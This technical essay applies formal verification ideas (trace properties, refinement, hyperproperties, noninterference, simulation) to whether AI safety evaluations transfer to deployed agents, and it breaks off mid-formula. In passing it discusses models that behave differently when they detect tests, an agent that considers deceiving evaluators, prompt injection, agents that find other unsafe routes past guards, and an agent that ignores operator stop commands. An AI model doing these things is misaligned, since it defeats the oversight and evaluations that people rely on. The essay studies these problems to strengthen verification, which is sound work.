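# Whether safety properties verified on behaviour hold in the system that implements it

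## Behaviour, specification and implementation

In computer science, a specification is an abstract description of the behaviour a system may have, and an implementation is the system that runs. Formal verification is the study of how to prove that an implementation meets its specification. A similar problem arises when a developer claims that an AI model is safe. The evidence is usually records of what the model did under test. The system that can cause harm is a neural network with particular weights, stored in a particular number format, running on particular chips, inside software that turns its text into actions. Whether a property of the records also holds for the running system depends on how the two are related, and computer scientists had developed most of the vocabulary for describing that relation before anyone built a large language model.

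### Traces, systems and properties

A trace records one run of a system as a sequence of states or events. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a system as a non-empty set of traces, one for each way a run could go. It makes every trace infinite, repeating the last state forever if the run stops, so that the same definitions cover finite and infinite runs. A trace property is also a set of traces, those that some rule allows. A system T satisfies a property P when every trace of T is in P, written T ⊆ P.

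Their first worked example is the policy that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Written as a set, it is

NRW = { t : there are no positions i < j such that t[i] is a file read and t[j] is a network write }.

Clarkson and Schneider had ordinary programs in mind, but the rule also fits a present-day office product. A company might give its staff an assistant, built on a language model, that can open files on the company's drive and send messages to people outside. The company does not want the contents of its files to leave the company, so it adopts NRW as a crude rule that it can check. A session in which the assistant messages a supplier and then opens the price list obeys the rule. If the assistant opens the price list first, the message breaks the rule, even if it contains only a greeting. NRW therefore blocks a lot of harmless work, but the company can check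 it by looking only at the order of events.

Both sessions contain the same two actions, so a check on single actions misses the difference in their order. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) includes a weaker version of NRW, under which an agent that has read untrusted content must get fresh confirmation before it sends anything. For this rule and three others, the paper constructs a violating trace in which each call is legitimate on its own, so a guard that inspects one call at a time catches none of the violations. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives similar cases, in which a money transfer is dangerous because of where the payee's name came from and a deletion is dangerous because nobody approved it.

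NRW is also a safety property in the technical sense, because an observer can detect any violation after finitely many steps and no later event repairs it.

Whoever defines a trace decides what it records. *AutoSpec* (2026), a paper on safety rules for agents, records for each event a timestamp, an event type, a snapshot of the state, the action and the tool's output. Kekatos and colleagues record user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning. A property can only distinguish between things that the trace records. For example, one of Kekatos and colleagues' rules required an earlier approval for every risky action. When they replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, the rule fired on every risky action, approved or not, because the recordings contain no approval events.

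For the example assistant, a "network write" means a call to the message-sending tool, and a trace covers one session from the first request to the close. The definition of a network write is this narrow because, if the model runs in a vendor's data centre, every file the assistant opens crosses the network to reach the model. If that counted as a network write, no session that used a file could obey NRW.

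### Refinement and the direction of inference

Programmers often reach a working program from a specification by stepwise refinement: they write a series of descriptions, each more concrete than the last, until a computer can execute the final one. One description refines another when every behaviour that it permits is also a behaviour that the more abstract one permits. In terms of traces this is inclusion, S ⊆ T. Often the vocabularies differ. A specification may describe a queue where the program has an array, and the assistant's logs contain thousands of low-level entries where NRW knows only reads and writes. Clarkson and Schneider handle this with an interpretation function, which translates each concrete trace into an abstract one; inclusion then has to hold for the translated traces. (Simulation, a step-by-step matching of the concrete system's moves, is one way to prove inclusion,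 and bisimulation is a stricter matching that works in both directions.)

Refinement is useful because if S ⊆ T and T ⊆ P, then S ⊆ P. Any trace of S is also a trace of T, and P allows every trace of T.

Suppose the company's engineers add a gate to the assistant's software, a few lines of code that disable the messaging tool as soon as the assistant opens a file. Let T be the set of all sessions that the gate would let through. T is enormous, and most of its sessions are nonsense that no trained model would produce, but an engineer can prove that T satisfies NRW by reading the gate's code, without knowing anything about the neural network. The engineer must then show that the real assistant S lies inside T, which means showing that no message can bypass the gate. That may be hard, but it is a question about ordinary software. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) contains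 a proof with a similar structure. Its enforcement procedure returns a model's tool call only if the trace still complies with the specification once the call is added, and returns an error call if it finds no such tool call within a fixed number of attempts. An induction over the agent's steps then shows that every run that ends in the designated safe state complied throughout.

The short argument is valid for any rule about single traces. It can fail for hyperproperties, which are rules about a system's whole set of traces, such as the requirement that outputs not depend on a secret.

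Let O be the set of traces that testers have recorded, which is a subset of S. If the tests went well, O satisfies P, but this doesn't show that the traces in S outside O do too. For example, two assistants could behave identically in every recorded session. One never sends a message after reading a file. The other sends one after reading any file in a folder called "Legal", which no tester opened. Both meet the premises O ⊆ S and O ⊆ P, but only the first satisfies NRW. Refinement guarantees that a property of a set of traces also holds for its subsets, but testers have only the subset O and need to know whether the property holds for all of S.

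More testing enlarges O, but no feasible amount can close the gap. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word-pieces that language models read, there are 10^100 different prompts of just twenty tokens. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) defines an interaction history as an alternating sequence of an evaluator's inputs and an agent's responses, and a behavioural test as a finite procedure whose outcome depends only on what the evaluator can observe. By these definitions, any test reaches only a finite set of histories and leaves the rest unchecked. Testing is still useful, and Santos-Grueiro does not conclude otherwise. A failed test proves that S violates P, since it records a trace outside P. If testers draw their cases from the same distribution as real use, they can also put a statistical upper bound on how often violations occur, though this is weaker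 than showing inclusion.

### What actually runs

A language model computes, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software splits the input text into tokens and turns each one into numbers, which the network combines with its weights, typically billions of numbers fixed by training. A sampling routine then picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a token that marks the end. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different traces. The standard formula for the probabilities gives every token a value above zero, so unless the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, the set of traces of an unguarded model contains practically every text within its length limit, including texts containing requests for forbidden actions. The traces of a model on its own then cannot all belong to a property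 like NRW. A claim about the model has to concern how probable a violation is, or rest on other software that stops the violation.

A behavioural evaluation judges a model by its outputs or actions alone. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a task as a test with set inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and evaluators run several because outputs vary from run to run. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, and the outcome is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has made a booking, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A transcript in this sense is a trace, and it contains more than the traces Kekatos and colleagues use because it includes the model's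 reasoning. However, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), most agent benchmarks check only whether the final output matches the expected result and report a pass rate. Such a pass rate provides no evidence about NRW, because it does not preserve the order of events.

The scaffold is the ordinary software that feeds a model its inputs and turns its outputs into actions. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists its usual parts: a fixed system prompt that frames the task, code that recognises a tool request in the model's output and passes it to the right program, and code that extracts the final answer. In the example assistant, the network produces text requesting that a file be opened or a message sent, and the scaffold carries out the request. This is why the gate belongs in the scaffold and why,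 as Anthropic points out, a test of an agent is always a test of the scaffold and the model together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes in its glossary between an AI model, which processes inputs and generates outputs, and an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as user interfaces and content filters.

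A build is one deployable copy of a model in a given number format and runtime. Developers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory (quantization), which changes each weight slightly, and chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently. These effects are usually small. Faults in the software that runs a build can also change its output. Such faults degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, and users complained. Anthropic blamed "infrastructure bugs alone", InfoQ (2025) reported. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on the TPU servers corrupted the output of several models for days, and a latent compiler bug affected requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality*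 (2025), also lists the older Opus 3 among the affected models and marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

### From the test record to the running assistant

Suppose the company's vendor has tested the model thoroughly and found no violation of NRW. Inferring from this that NRW holds for the assistant on the company's machines takes four steps, and the inference can fail at any of them.

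The first step, from O to S, goes from tested to untested inputs. This step is harder if the model can distinguish tests from real use, a capacity known as evaluation awareness. The untested sessions then differ from the tested ones in a way that can affect the model's behaviour, and a larger test of the same kind does not help.

The evaluated model and the deployed build each have a set of traces, and there is no general reason for either set to be a subset of the other. Rounding can make a bad continuation more or less likely. To establish that the deployed build inherits a guarantee by refinement, someone has to show that its traces are a subset of the evaluated model's.

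A bare model's traces contain text, and NRW is about file reads and network writes, so the rule does not apply until a scaffold turns the text into actions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the effect of scaffolds with tests that apply to both bare models and agents. It ran six leading models through four safety benchmarks, directly and inside three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds left the pooled safety score within two percentage points of the direct one. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model and then merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because the splitting removed the multiple-choice options from most of those calls. Its effect also differed between models. On questions that test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it lowered the score of Anthropic's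 Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. These benchmarks score answers to questions and do not test rules about the order of actions, so the results don't estimate how often an assistant would break NRW, but they support Gringras's conclusion that each configuration needs its own test.

The last step goes from behaviour to internal mechanism. Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly. Its final output is the same as that of an agent that never considered deception, although the implications for safety are quite different. Similarly, the example assistant might keep to NRW because training has made the model very unlikely to request a message after a file read, or because the gate refuses the model's constant requests to do so. A record of completed actions would be the same in both cases, but a record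 that included refused requests would distinguish them. Clarkson and Schneider leave the contents of a state open, so a trace could in principle also include the network's internal activity, though a behavioural evaluation, by definition, does not use that activity.

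## Stating the safety claim and finding its type

Claims such as "the model is honest" and "it refuses harmful requests" are too loose to test or prove until someone says what would make them false. The evidence against a claim might be a moment in one session, a session that runs forever without an answer, a pair of sessions that differ where they should match, an average, or activity inside the network. Each kind of evidence corresponds to a different type of claim.

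| Type | Example | What a violation looks like | Can finite observation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The assistant never sends a message after it has opened a file | One session, up to the moment of the message | Yes, one recorded session is enough |
| Liveness | The agent eventually obeys every request to stop | A session in which the agent never stops | No, since it could still stop later |
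| Hyperproperty | The agent acts the same whether or not the prompt looks like a test | Two sessions with the same task and different actions | Yes for this example, with two sessions, but not for every hyperproperty |
| Rate over a stated distribution | The model refuses at least 99% of harmful requests drawn from a stated source | A true refusal rate below 99% | Only statistically, with some chance of error |
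| Internal mechanism | No internal signal that detects tests influences the model's actions | Activity in the network that carries such a signal to the output | Not from outputs alone, since networks with identical outputs can differ inside |

Turning a loose safety claim into a precise one is hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and verifying the behaviour of agents, and calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated requirements from ordinary language into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. These rates may not hold elsewhere, but mistranslation is a risk in any setting, because a valid proof of the mistranslated claim is easy to mistake for a proof of the original.

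### Two loose claims made precise

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that the listener accept it. Honesty is therefore different from never stating a falsehood, which is a rule about single sessions that a sincerely mistaken model would break without lying. A session in which a model lies contains the statement but usually not the belief, so the benchmark compares sessions. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition whose truth is known. One prompt pressures the model to misstate it, for instance by asking for a press statement that would be easier to write if the facts were different. Other prompts ask about the proposition neutrally, at least three times, to find out what the model consistently answers when it has no reason to lie. A second language model identifies the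 value each answer gives to the proposition, and a program compares them. If the answer under pressure contradicts the consistent neutral answer, the example counts as a lie. The honesty score is one minus the proportion of lies.

The loose claim has become a comparison between runs, and then a rate. Comparing statements with beliefs rather than with the truth changes the result. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A developer who read "honest" as "accurate" would have reported progress as compute increased, while honesty in the other sense tended to decline. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the correlations are weak evidence about current ones, but the two readings are still different claims.

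The score also depends on smaller decisions. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, which gives it a score of 73.4%, yet none of the models in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46%. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automated pipeline 86.4% of the time. The score also describes a model's configuration more than the model itself. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the released version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 53.6% on the same benchmark, and between 75.5% and 81.2% when its internal activations were adjusted as it ran.

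Read as a safety claim, "It refuses harmful requests" means that no session contains a harmful request followed by an answer that complies. No unguarded model can satisfy that. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even models trained to behave well retain a small but non-zero probability of undesired responses. Developers therefore report rates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses benign ones. It also notes that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the bare API. A usable claim therefore has to specify where the requests come from, what counts as complying, and which configuration answers them.

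### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists still use the definitions that Alpern and Schneider gave in *Defining Liveness* (1985). Let t be an infinite trace, m a finite sequence of states and u an infinite one, and write mu for m followed by u.

P is a safety property if every t ∉ P has a finite beginning m such that mu ∉ P for every u.

P is a liveness property if, for every m, there is some u such that mu ∈ P.

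In the first definition, m is the record of the run up to a "bad thing" that nothing later can repair. For NRW, the rule against network writes after file reads, m ends with the forbidden write. Under the second definition, a run can still be repaired at any point, so no finite record can refute a liveness property.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) states 30 properties for systems of cooperating agents in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In its example of an automated financial planner, a safety property forbids the agent that handles transactions from investing before another agent has calculated the risk. A liveness property requires every user request to eventually receive a response.

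The bad thing can also build up over a session. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, limited how much a calendar agent could disclose in total during a session. An agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked none of the harmless control runs. The limit is still a safety property, because a single trace is enough to identify the exact action that exceeded it.

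A developer can often replace a liveness claim with a safety claim by adding a deadline. For example, "the agent eventually stops when told to" becomes "the agent stops within ten seconds of being told to", which an observer can refute by timing the agent. The second claim is usually what people wanted, because the first allows any delay.

Most useful requirements have both a safety part and a liveness part. "The agent asks for approval and then makes the purchase" combines a safety property, that no purchase precedes approval, with a liveness property, that the purchase eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let C be the set of traces whose finite beginnings can all be continued into P. C is a safety property because any trace outside it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into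 P. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside C. The traces in both C and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence m can be continued into L. If some continuation of m is in P, that continuation is in L. If none is, every continuation of m is outside C and therefore in L.

The split is a useful check on safety claims because an agent that does nothing satisfies NRW and most rules like it. For the same reason, a refusal rate on harmful requests means little without the refusal rate on benign ones. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey's reviewers had only this one study, but the blocking rate alone would have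 given a very different impression of the same system.

### The secret bit

Refinement preserves safety and liveness, which are both rules about single traces, but it may not preserve claims that compare traces. Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, where each set of traces is a system that the policy permits. A system T satisfies a trace property P when T ⊆ P, and it satisfies a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H. Any trace property P can be written as the hyperproperty containing all subsets of P, so hyperproperties are more general.

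Their example of what can go wrong is a system π that holds a secret bit. On each run it outputs 0, 1 or the secret, and nothing fixes which. The policy is that the possible outputs are independent of the secret. Four traces are possible:

- t1: the secret is 0 and the output is 0
- t2: the secret is 1 and the output is 1
- t3: the secret is 0 and the output is 1
- t4: the secret is 1 and the output is 0

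π contains all four, because it may output either constant whatever the secret is. It satisfies the policy: someone who sees a 1 cannot tell whether the run was t2 or t3. Now consider a system π′ that always outputs the secret. Its traces are t1 and t2, so π′ ⊆ π, and by the usual definition π′ refines π. Yet it reveals the secret every time. Neither t1 nor t2 is at fault, since π contains both and is secure. The leak comes from the absence of t3 and t4.

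A programmer who reads π as a specification could produce π′ in good faith, because the specification leaves the choice of output open. *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001) shows how an ordinary design decision can have the same effect. Its example system has two public events and one secret event, which can happen in any order and at most once each. Someone who sees only the public events learns nothing about the secret one. The designer then decides that the second public event may occur only after the first public event or the secret event. Now an observer who sees the second public event without the first knows that the secret event has happened.

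A hyperproperty is subset-closed if, whenever a system satisfies it, every subset of its traces does too. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement by removing traces preserves exactly the subset-closed hyperproperties. It preserves these because each refinement is a subset of the original system. If a hyperproperty H is not subset-closed, some system satisfies H but has a subset that does not, and that subset is a refinement that violates H. Stronger relations, such as Mantel's restricted refinement operators and the "pop-refinement" of the Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project*, preserve some or all of the remaining hyperproperties. The theorem is close to a restatement of the definition, so most of the effort goes into determining whether a given claim is subset-closed.

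### Noninterference in two versions

The secret-bit policy belongs to a family of requirements called noninterference. *Wanilla* (2025), a paper on analysing WebAssembly programs, gives a compact version for a program S whose output depends only on its input: for all inputs i1 and i2 that agree on their public parts, S(i1) and S(i2) agree on their public parts. This can be read as confidentiality, meaning that an observer cannot learn secrets from public outputs, or as integrity, meaning that untrusted inputs cannot alter trusted state. The integrity reading suits prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a document, hoping an agent will follow them.

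For systems that can behave in several ways on the same input, there are several versions of noninterference, and they fare differently under refinement. Observational determinism requires that any two traces that look the same to a public observer at the start look the same throughout:

for all t, t′ ∈ T: if t and t′ start alike, then t and t′ look alike.

Observational determinism is subset-closed, because removing a trace from T leaves fewer pairs to check and can't make any remaining pair fail. A system that always outputs 0 satisfies it, but the system π does not, because t1 and t3 start alike to anyone who can't see the secret and then show different outputs.

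Generalized noninterference allows visible variation and asks for something else:

for all t1, t2 ∈ T, there is a t3 ∈ T with the secret inputs of t1 and the public events of t2.

The words "there is" mean that removing a trace can violate the requirement. In π, the traces t1 and t2 require a trace with secret 0 and output 1, which is t3. (In the opposite order, they require t4.) If an engineer removes t3, the requirement fails for t1 and t2, although neither has changed. Generalized noninterference is therefore not subset-closed.

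Neither version is much use for language models as it stands. A model that samples its output can produce different texts from the same prompt, so it violates observational determinism even if it leaks nothing. Because it can produce practically any text from any prompt, it also satisfies generalized noninterference almost automatically, even if it leaks a lot. Suppose a model outputs its secret bit with probability 0.6 and the opposite bit with probability 0.4. Either output is possible whatever the secret is, but an observer who sees a few answers can make a good guess at it. Operators commonly set the sampler to pick the most likely token every time. This only removes traces, as the programmer did in turning π into π′, but the model then outputs the secret on every run.

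The remedy is to compare probabilities. Probabilistic noninterference requires each public trace to have the same probability whatever the secret is. The model in the example fails this test before anyone changes the sampler. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works out a version for programs that call language models and may never finish, a case for which it reports finding no settled definition. Its version matches the ordinary definition when the model is deterministic. But Clarkson and Schneider warn that refining a system by removing traces can break probabilistic claims too. The probabilities of the remaining traces have to rise so that they still sum to one, and they may rise by different amounts for different secrets.

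### Hypersafety and k-safety

The bad thing for a safety property is a finite beginning of a trace. Clarkson and Schneider extend the idea by letting the bad thing be a finite set M of finite traces. H is a safety hyperproperty, or hypersafety, if every system T that violates H has such a set M. Each member of M must be the beginning of some trace of T, and every system that contains continuations of all the members of M must also violate H. If M never needs more than k members, H is k-safety. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1. Observational determinism is 2-safety, because two runs that start alike and then visibly differ are enough to refute it.

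Some requirements involve larger values of k. Suppose a system splits a password into k shares, any one of which is useless alone, and can output a share on each run. The requirement that it never output all k shares across all its runs is k-safety. An assistant that reveals a different fragment of a confidential document in each session raises the same problem, and reviewing each session separately would not find it. If the requirement must hold for every possible k at once, it is still hypersafety but not k-safety for any fixed k.

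All safety hyperproperties are subset-closed. Suppose a set of traces T satisfies a safety hyperproperty H, but some subset T′ does not. Then T′ contains continuations of every member of some bad set M. Those continuations are also in T, so T violates H, which contradicts the assumption. Generalized noninterference is not subset-closed, so it cannot be hypersafety. The converse is false. The rule "every request eventually gets a response" is subset-closed, as all rules about single traces are, but no finite set of finite traces can refute it.

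### Running copies side by side

Clarkson and Schneider prove that every k-safety hyperproperty of a system S is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of the product of k copies of S. The construction is called self-composition. For k = 2, each trace of the product S × S is a pair of traces of S advancing together one step at a time, so a bad pair of traces in S becomes a single bad trace in S × S. For an ordinary program, one can write the code twice, rename every variable in the second copy, and run the two copies one after the other. Noninterference then becomes the claim that if the public variables of the two copies match before execution, they match when it finishes. A verifier can prove this with the same methods it uses for any other safety property.

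Pandey and colleagues apply the construction to a scheduling assistant. Its user has allowed it to share which slots are free, but not why the others are busy. Their tool takes a small formal model of the assistant, makes two copies, and uses a constraint solver to look for a pair of runs with the same task and the same free slots but different offers. The solver finds one. In the first run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In the second, the same busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. The recipient could learn something about the interview from the offer, although each offer is reasonable by itself.

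A system that produced only one run would satisfy the requirement, because that run would have no other run to differ from. A monitor, a program that watches an agent's runs for violations, must therefore let every run through if it sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Pandey and colleagues also gave the two scheduling runs to nine language models, which judged them one action at a time. Eight models blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked an action in 3 of its 30. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

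With a neural network, self-composition makes violations easier to find, but proving that there are none is still hard. Anyone can run two sessions and compare them, but a proof has to cover all pairs of sessions. As *PACE* (2026) points out, that requires an adequate model of the paired runs, including how the agent chooses what to pass to its tools. The solver's guarantee covers only the small formal model, so it does not extend to a deployed assistant that the model describes badly. The alternative is to remove the dependence by design. If the component that writes the offer receives only the list of free slots, the reasons for the busy ones cannot affect what it writes, though it also loses whatever help that information would have given.

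### Acting the same in tests and in use

A developer who wants to rely on test results needs the agent to act the same whether or not the prompt looks like a test. As a claim about two traces, this reads:

for all t, t′ ∈ S: if task(t) = task(t′), then act(t) = act(t′).

Here task(t) is the content of the request with any signs of a test removed, and act(t) is the part of the agent's behaviour that matters for safety. If every session ends, a violation is a pair of finite traces, so the claim is a 2-safety property and therefore subset-closed.

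Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the two functions. Some signs of a test should change what an agent does. An emergency assistant that receives a message marked as a drill should not send a real ambulance, so task(t) must keep the word "drill". The function act(t) can be too fine or too coarse. If it records exact wording, almost any two sessions count as different. If it records only whether the agent complied or refused, it misses an agent that complies in both cases but does worse work in one.

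Pandey and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared paired runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task. Their first analysis found a clear and stable sign that the hidden reasons affected the agent's messages. When they read the raw outputs, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their software had been counting an incidental difference in wording. Under the definition that matched the policy, they found no leak in 80 episodes.

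Because models sample their outputs, the claim also needs a probabilistic form, in which, for each task, each value of act(t) has the same probability with and without the signs of a test. The set-based form would forbid all random variation, even variation unrelated to tests. But the probabilistic form is harder to check. No single run can show whether it holds, and a finite number of paired runs gives only statistical evidence, which is the kind that experiments on test-dependent behaviour can offer.

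Neither form implies that the agent behaves well. An agent that leaks files in tests and in real use satisfies both. The claim is useful as a premise in a longer argument. If the agent acts the same in both settings, and it acted harmlessly when tested on a task, then it acts harmlessly on that task in real use. This argument doesn't cover tasks that no one tested.

### Rates over all runs

A service contract might require a mean response time of at most one second. If the mean is taken within each run, the requirement applies to single traces. If it is taken over all runs, the requirement is a hyperproperty, as Clarkson and Schneider observe, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. This hyperproperty is not subset-closed. Two runs with response times of 0.2 and 1.6 seconds have a mean of 0.9 and meet the requirement, but the slow run alone does not. No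 finite set of observations can show that a system violates it, because enough quick runs elsewhere could always bring the mean down. A limit on the longest response time in any run is a safety property, because a single response over the limit breaks it.

Refusal rates and honesty scores have the same structure, with probabilities added. If D(x) is the probability that request x arrives, the refusal rate is

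r = Σ D(x) · Pr(the model refuses x),

where the sum runs over all harmful requests. The rate depends on the model and on D, so a rate without a stated distribution is incomplete. Two models with exactly the same set of possible traces can have very different rates.

A refusal rate can also fall when a developer adds a safeguard. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 990 of them, a rate of 99%. The developer then adds a filter that blocks 900 of the most obvious requests before they reach the model, all of which the model would have refused. The model refuses 90 of the remaining 100, a rate of 90%, and the number of harmful answers is still 10. The claim "at least 99% refusals" is now false, but "at most 10 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests received" is still true. The second claim counts what the developer cares about, and its denominator does not depend on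 which component refuses the requests.

The average also doesn't show where the failures are. With a refusal rate of 99%, the model could have a 1% chance of failing on every request, or it could always fail on one dangerous topic that makes up 1% of the requests. To rule out the second possibility, the developer has to make the stronger claim that Pr(the model refuses x) is at least 99% for every x. This claim no longer depends on D, but it has to hold even for requests that nobody has thought of.

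## Choosing the relation between the model of behaviour and the system

Trace inclusion preserves NRW from a specification to the running assistant, but not every claim a developer might want to make. "The operator can stop the agent at any time" and "fewer than one session in a thousand breaks the rule" need a closer match between the specification and the assistant. A closer match preserves more claims but is harder to prove, so a developer usually wants the weakest relation that preserves the claim in question.

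### Trace inclusion and refinement mappings

A direct proof of inclusion would have to cover every whole run, and there may be infinitely many, so most proof methods compare the two systems one step at a time. *Forward and Backward Simulations* (Lynch and Vaandrager, 1995) describes a system as a set of states, some of them start states, and a set of steps. Each step leads from one state to another and is labelled with an action. Some actions are external, such as opening a file, and others are internal, such as updating a counter. A trace here is the sequence of external actions in a run.

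A refinement mapping from a system A to a specification B is a function r from the states of A to the states of B that meets two conditions:

- If s is a start state of A, then r(s) is a start state of B.
- If A can step from s to s′, then B can get from r(s) to r(s′) by a sequence of steps with the same external actions.

The sequence may be empty if A's step is internal. By induction, every run of A maps to a run of B with the same trace, so A's traces are a subset of B's. The proof requires checking only single steps, however long the runs are.

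*Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) gives the example of a system that reads integers and, after each one, outputs the average so far. If it reads 3 and then −2, it outputs 3 and then ½. The specification stores a count and a total, while the implementation stores the whole list of inputs. The mapping sends the list to its length and sum. Between an input and the next output, it leaves out the newest number, because the specification adds a number to its total only when it produces the output. The proof that output steps match fails for a state in which the list contains something other than a number. No run reaches such a state, but a check on single steps does not exclude it. The prover must therefore first establish the invariant that the list contains only numbers, where an invariant is a fact that holds in every reachable state.

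There is no mapping in the opposite direction, although the two versions have the same visible behaviour. The version with a count and a total stores 2 and 1 after the inputs 3 and −2, and also after the inputs 0 and 1. No function can map that one state to both the list 3, −2 and the list 0, 1. The usual remedy is to add a history variable, which records past events without affecting what the system does. Once this version also records its inputs, the mapping is easy to write.

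### Forward simulation

A forward simulation allows several states of B to correspond to one state of A. It relates the states of A to states of B so that every start state of A has a partner among the start states of B. Also, if A steps from s to s′ and u is a partner of s, then B can get from u to some partner of s′ by steps with the same external actions. Lynch and Vaandrager show that a forward simulation amounts to a history variable combined with a refinement mapping.

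They also prove that if B is deterministic, meaning that it has one start state and the trace so far fixes its current state, then a forward simulation exists whenever A's finite traces are a subset of B's. This result applies to many rules for agents. A specification of NRW, for example, needs only two states, one for before the assistant first opens a file in a session and one for after, and the trace determines the current one. So if the assistant obeys NRW, a forward simulation can prove it, though finding the necessary invariants may still be hard.

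### Two agents and a stop command

Suppose two agents can each perform three actions: start, stop (in response to an operator's command) and finish. After starting, the responsive agent can either stop or finish. The committed agent chooses between stopping and finishing as it starts, so it either waits for a stop command or ignores any such command and works until it finishes.

| Agent | Possible steps |
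|---|---|
| Responsive | start leads to p; from p, both stop and finish are possible |
| Committed | start leads to q1 or q2; from q1, only stop is possible; from q2, only finish is possible |

Both agents have only the traces "start, stop" and "start, finish" and the beginnings of these traces. Lecture notes from RWTH Aachen use the same pattern, a(b + c) against ab + ac, to show that systems with equal traces can behave differently. An operator's stop command always works on the responsive agent once it has started, but has no effect on the committed agent in state q2.

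Pairing p with both q1 and q2 gives a forward simulation from the committed agent to the responsive one. A developer could therefore design the responsive agent, build the committed one, and correctly prove that the second refines the first, but the proof would not establish whether the operator can stop the committed agent.

There is no forward simulation in the other direction, even though the traces are equal, because a partner for p would have to allow both stop and finish. Proving inclusion in this direction requires knowing what happens later, so a backward simulation matches steps from the end of the run to the beginning. Every partner of a start state must be a start state, and if A steps from s to s′ and u′ is a partner of s′, then some partner of s must lead to u′ by steps with the same external actions. For the two agents, making q1 and q2 both partners of p gives a backward simulation.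 For infinite runs, Lynch and Vaandrager also require each state to have only finitely many partners.

A prophecy variable achieves the same thing within a refinement mapping. It predicts a later event, just as a history variable records an earlier one. If the responsive agent's state includes a prediction of whether it will stop or finish, the mapping can send p to q1 when the prediction is "stop" and to q2 when it is "finish". *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, adding history and prophecy variables makes a mapping possible when one specification implements another. Similarly, Lynch and Vaandrager show that whenever A's finite traces are a subset of B's, there is an intermediate system C with a forward simulation from A to C and a backward simulation from C to B. These theorems guarantee that a proof exists, but finding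 it can still be hard. Lamport and Merz write that they never managed to define the original kind of prophecy variable for a realistic example, and propose a simpler kind that predicts which of several actions will come next.

### Bisimulation

Bisimulation distinguishes the two agents. In its basic form, a bisimulation is a relation between states. If it relates s and t, then every step from s can be matched by a step from t with the same action, so that the resulting states are also related, and every step from t can be matched by a step from s in the same way.

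Suppose a bisimulation relates the start states of the two agents. The committed agent can start and reach q2. The responsive agent must match this by starting, which takes it to p, so the bisimulation must relate p and q2. But p allows stop and q2 does not, so no such bisimulation exists.

Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner devised a logic that expresses the difference. Its formulas start from "true" and use "not", "and" and two operators for each action a:

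- ⟨a⟩φ means that some a-step leads to a state where φ holds.
- [a]φ means that every a-step leads to a state where φ holds.

The formula that separates the agents is

[start]⟨stop⟩true,

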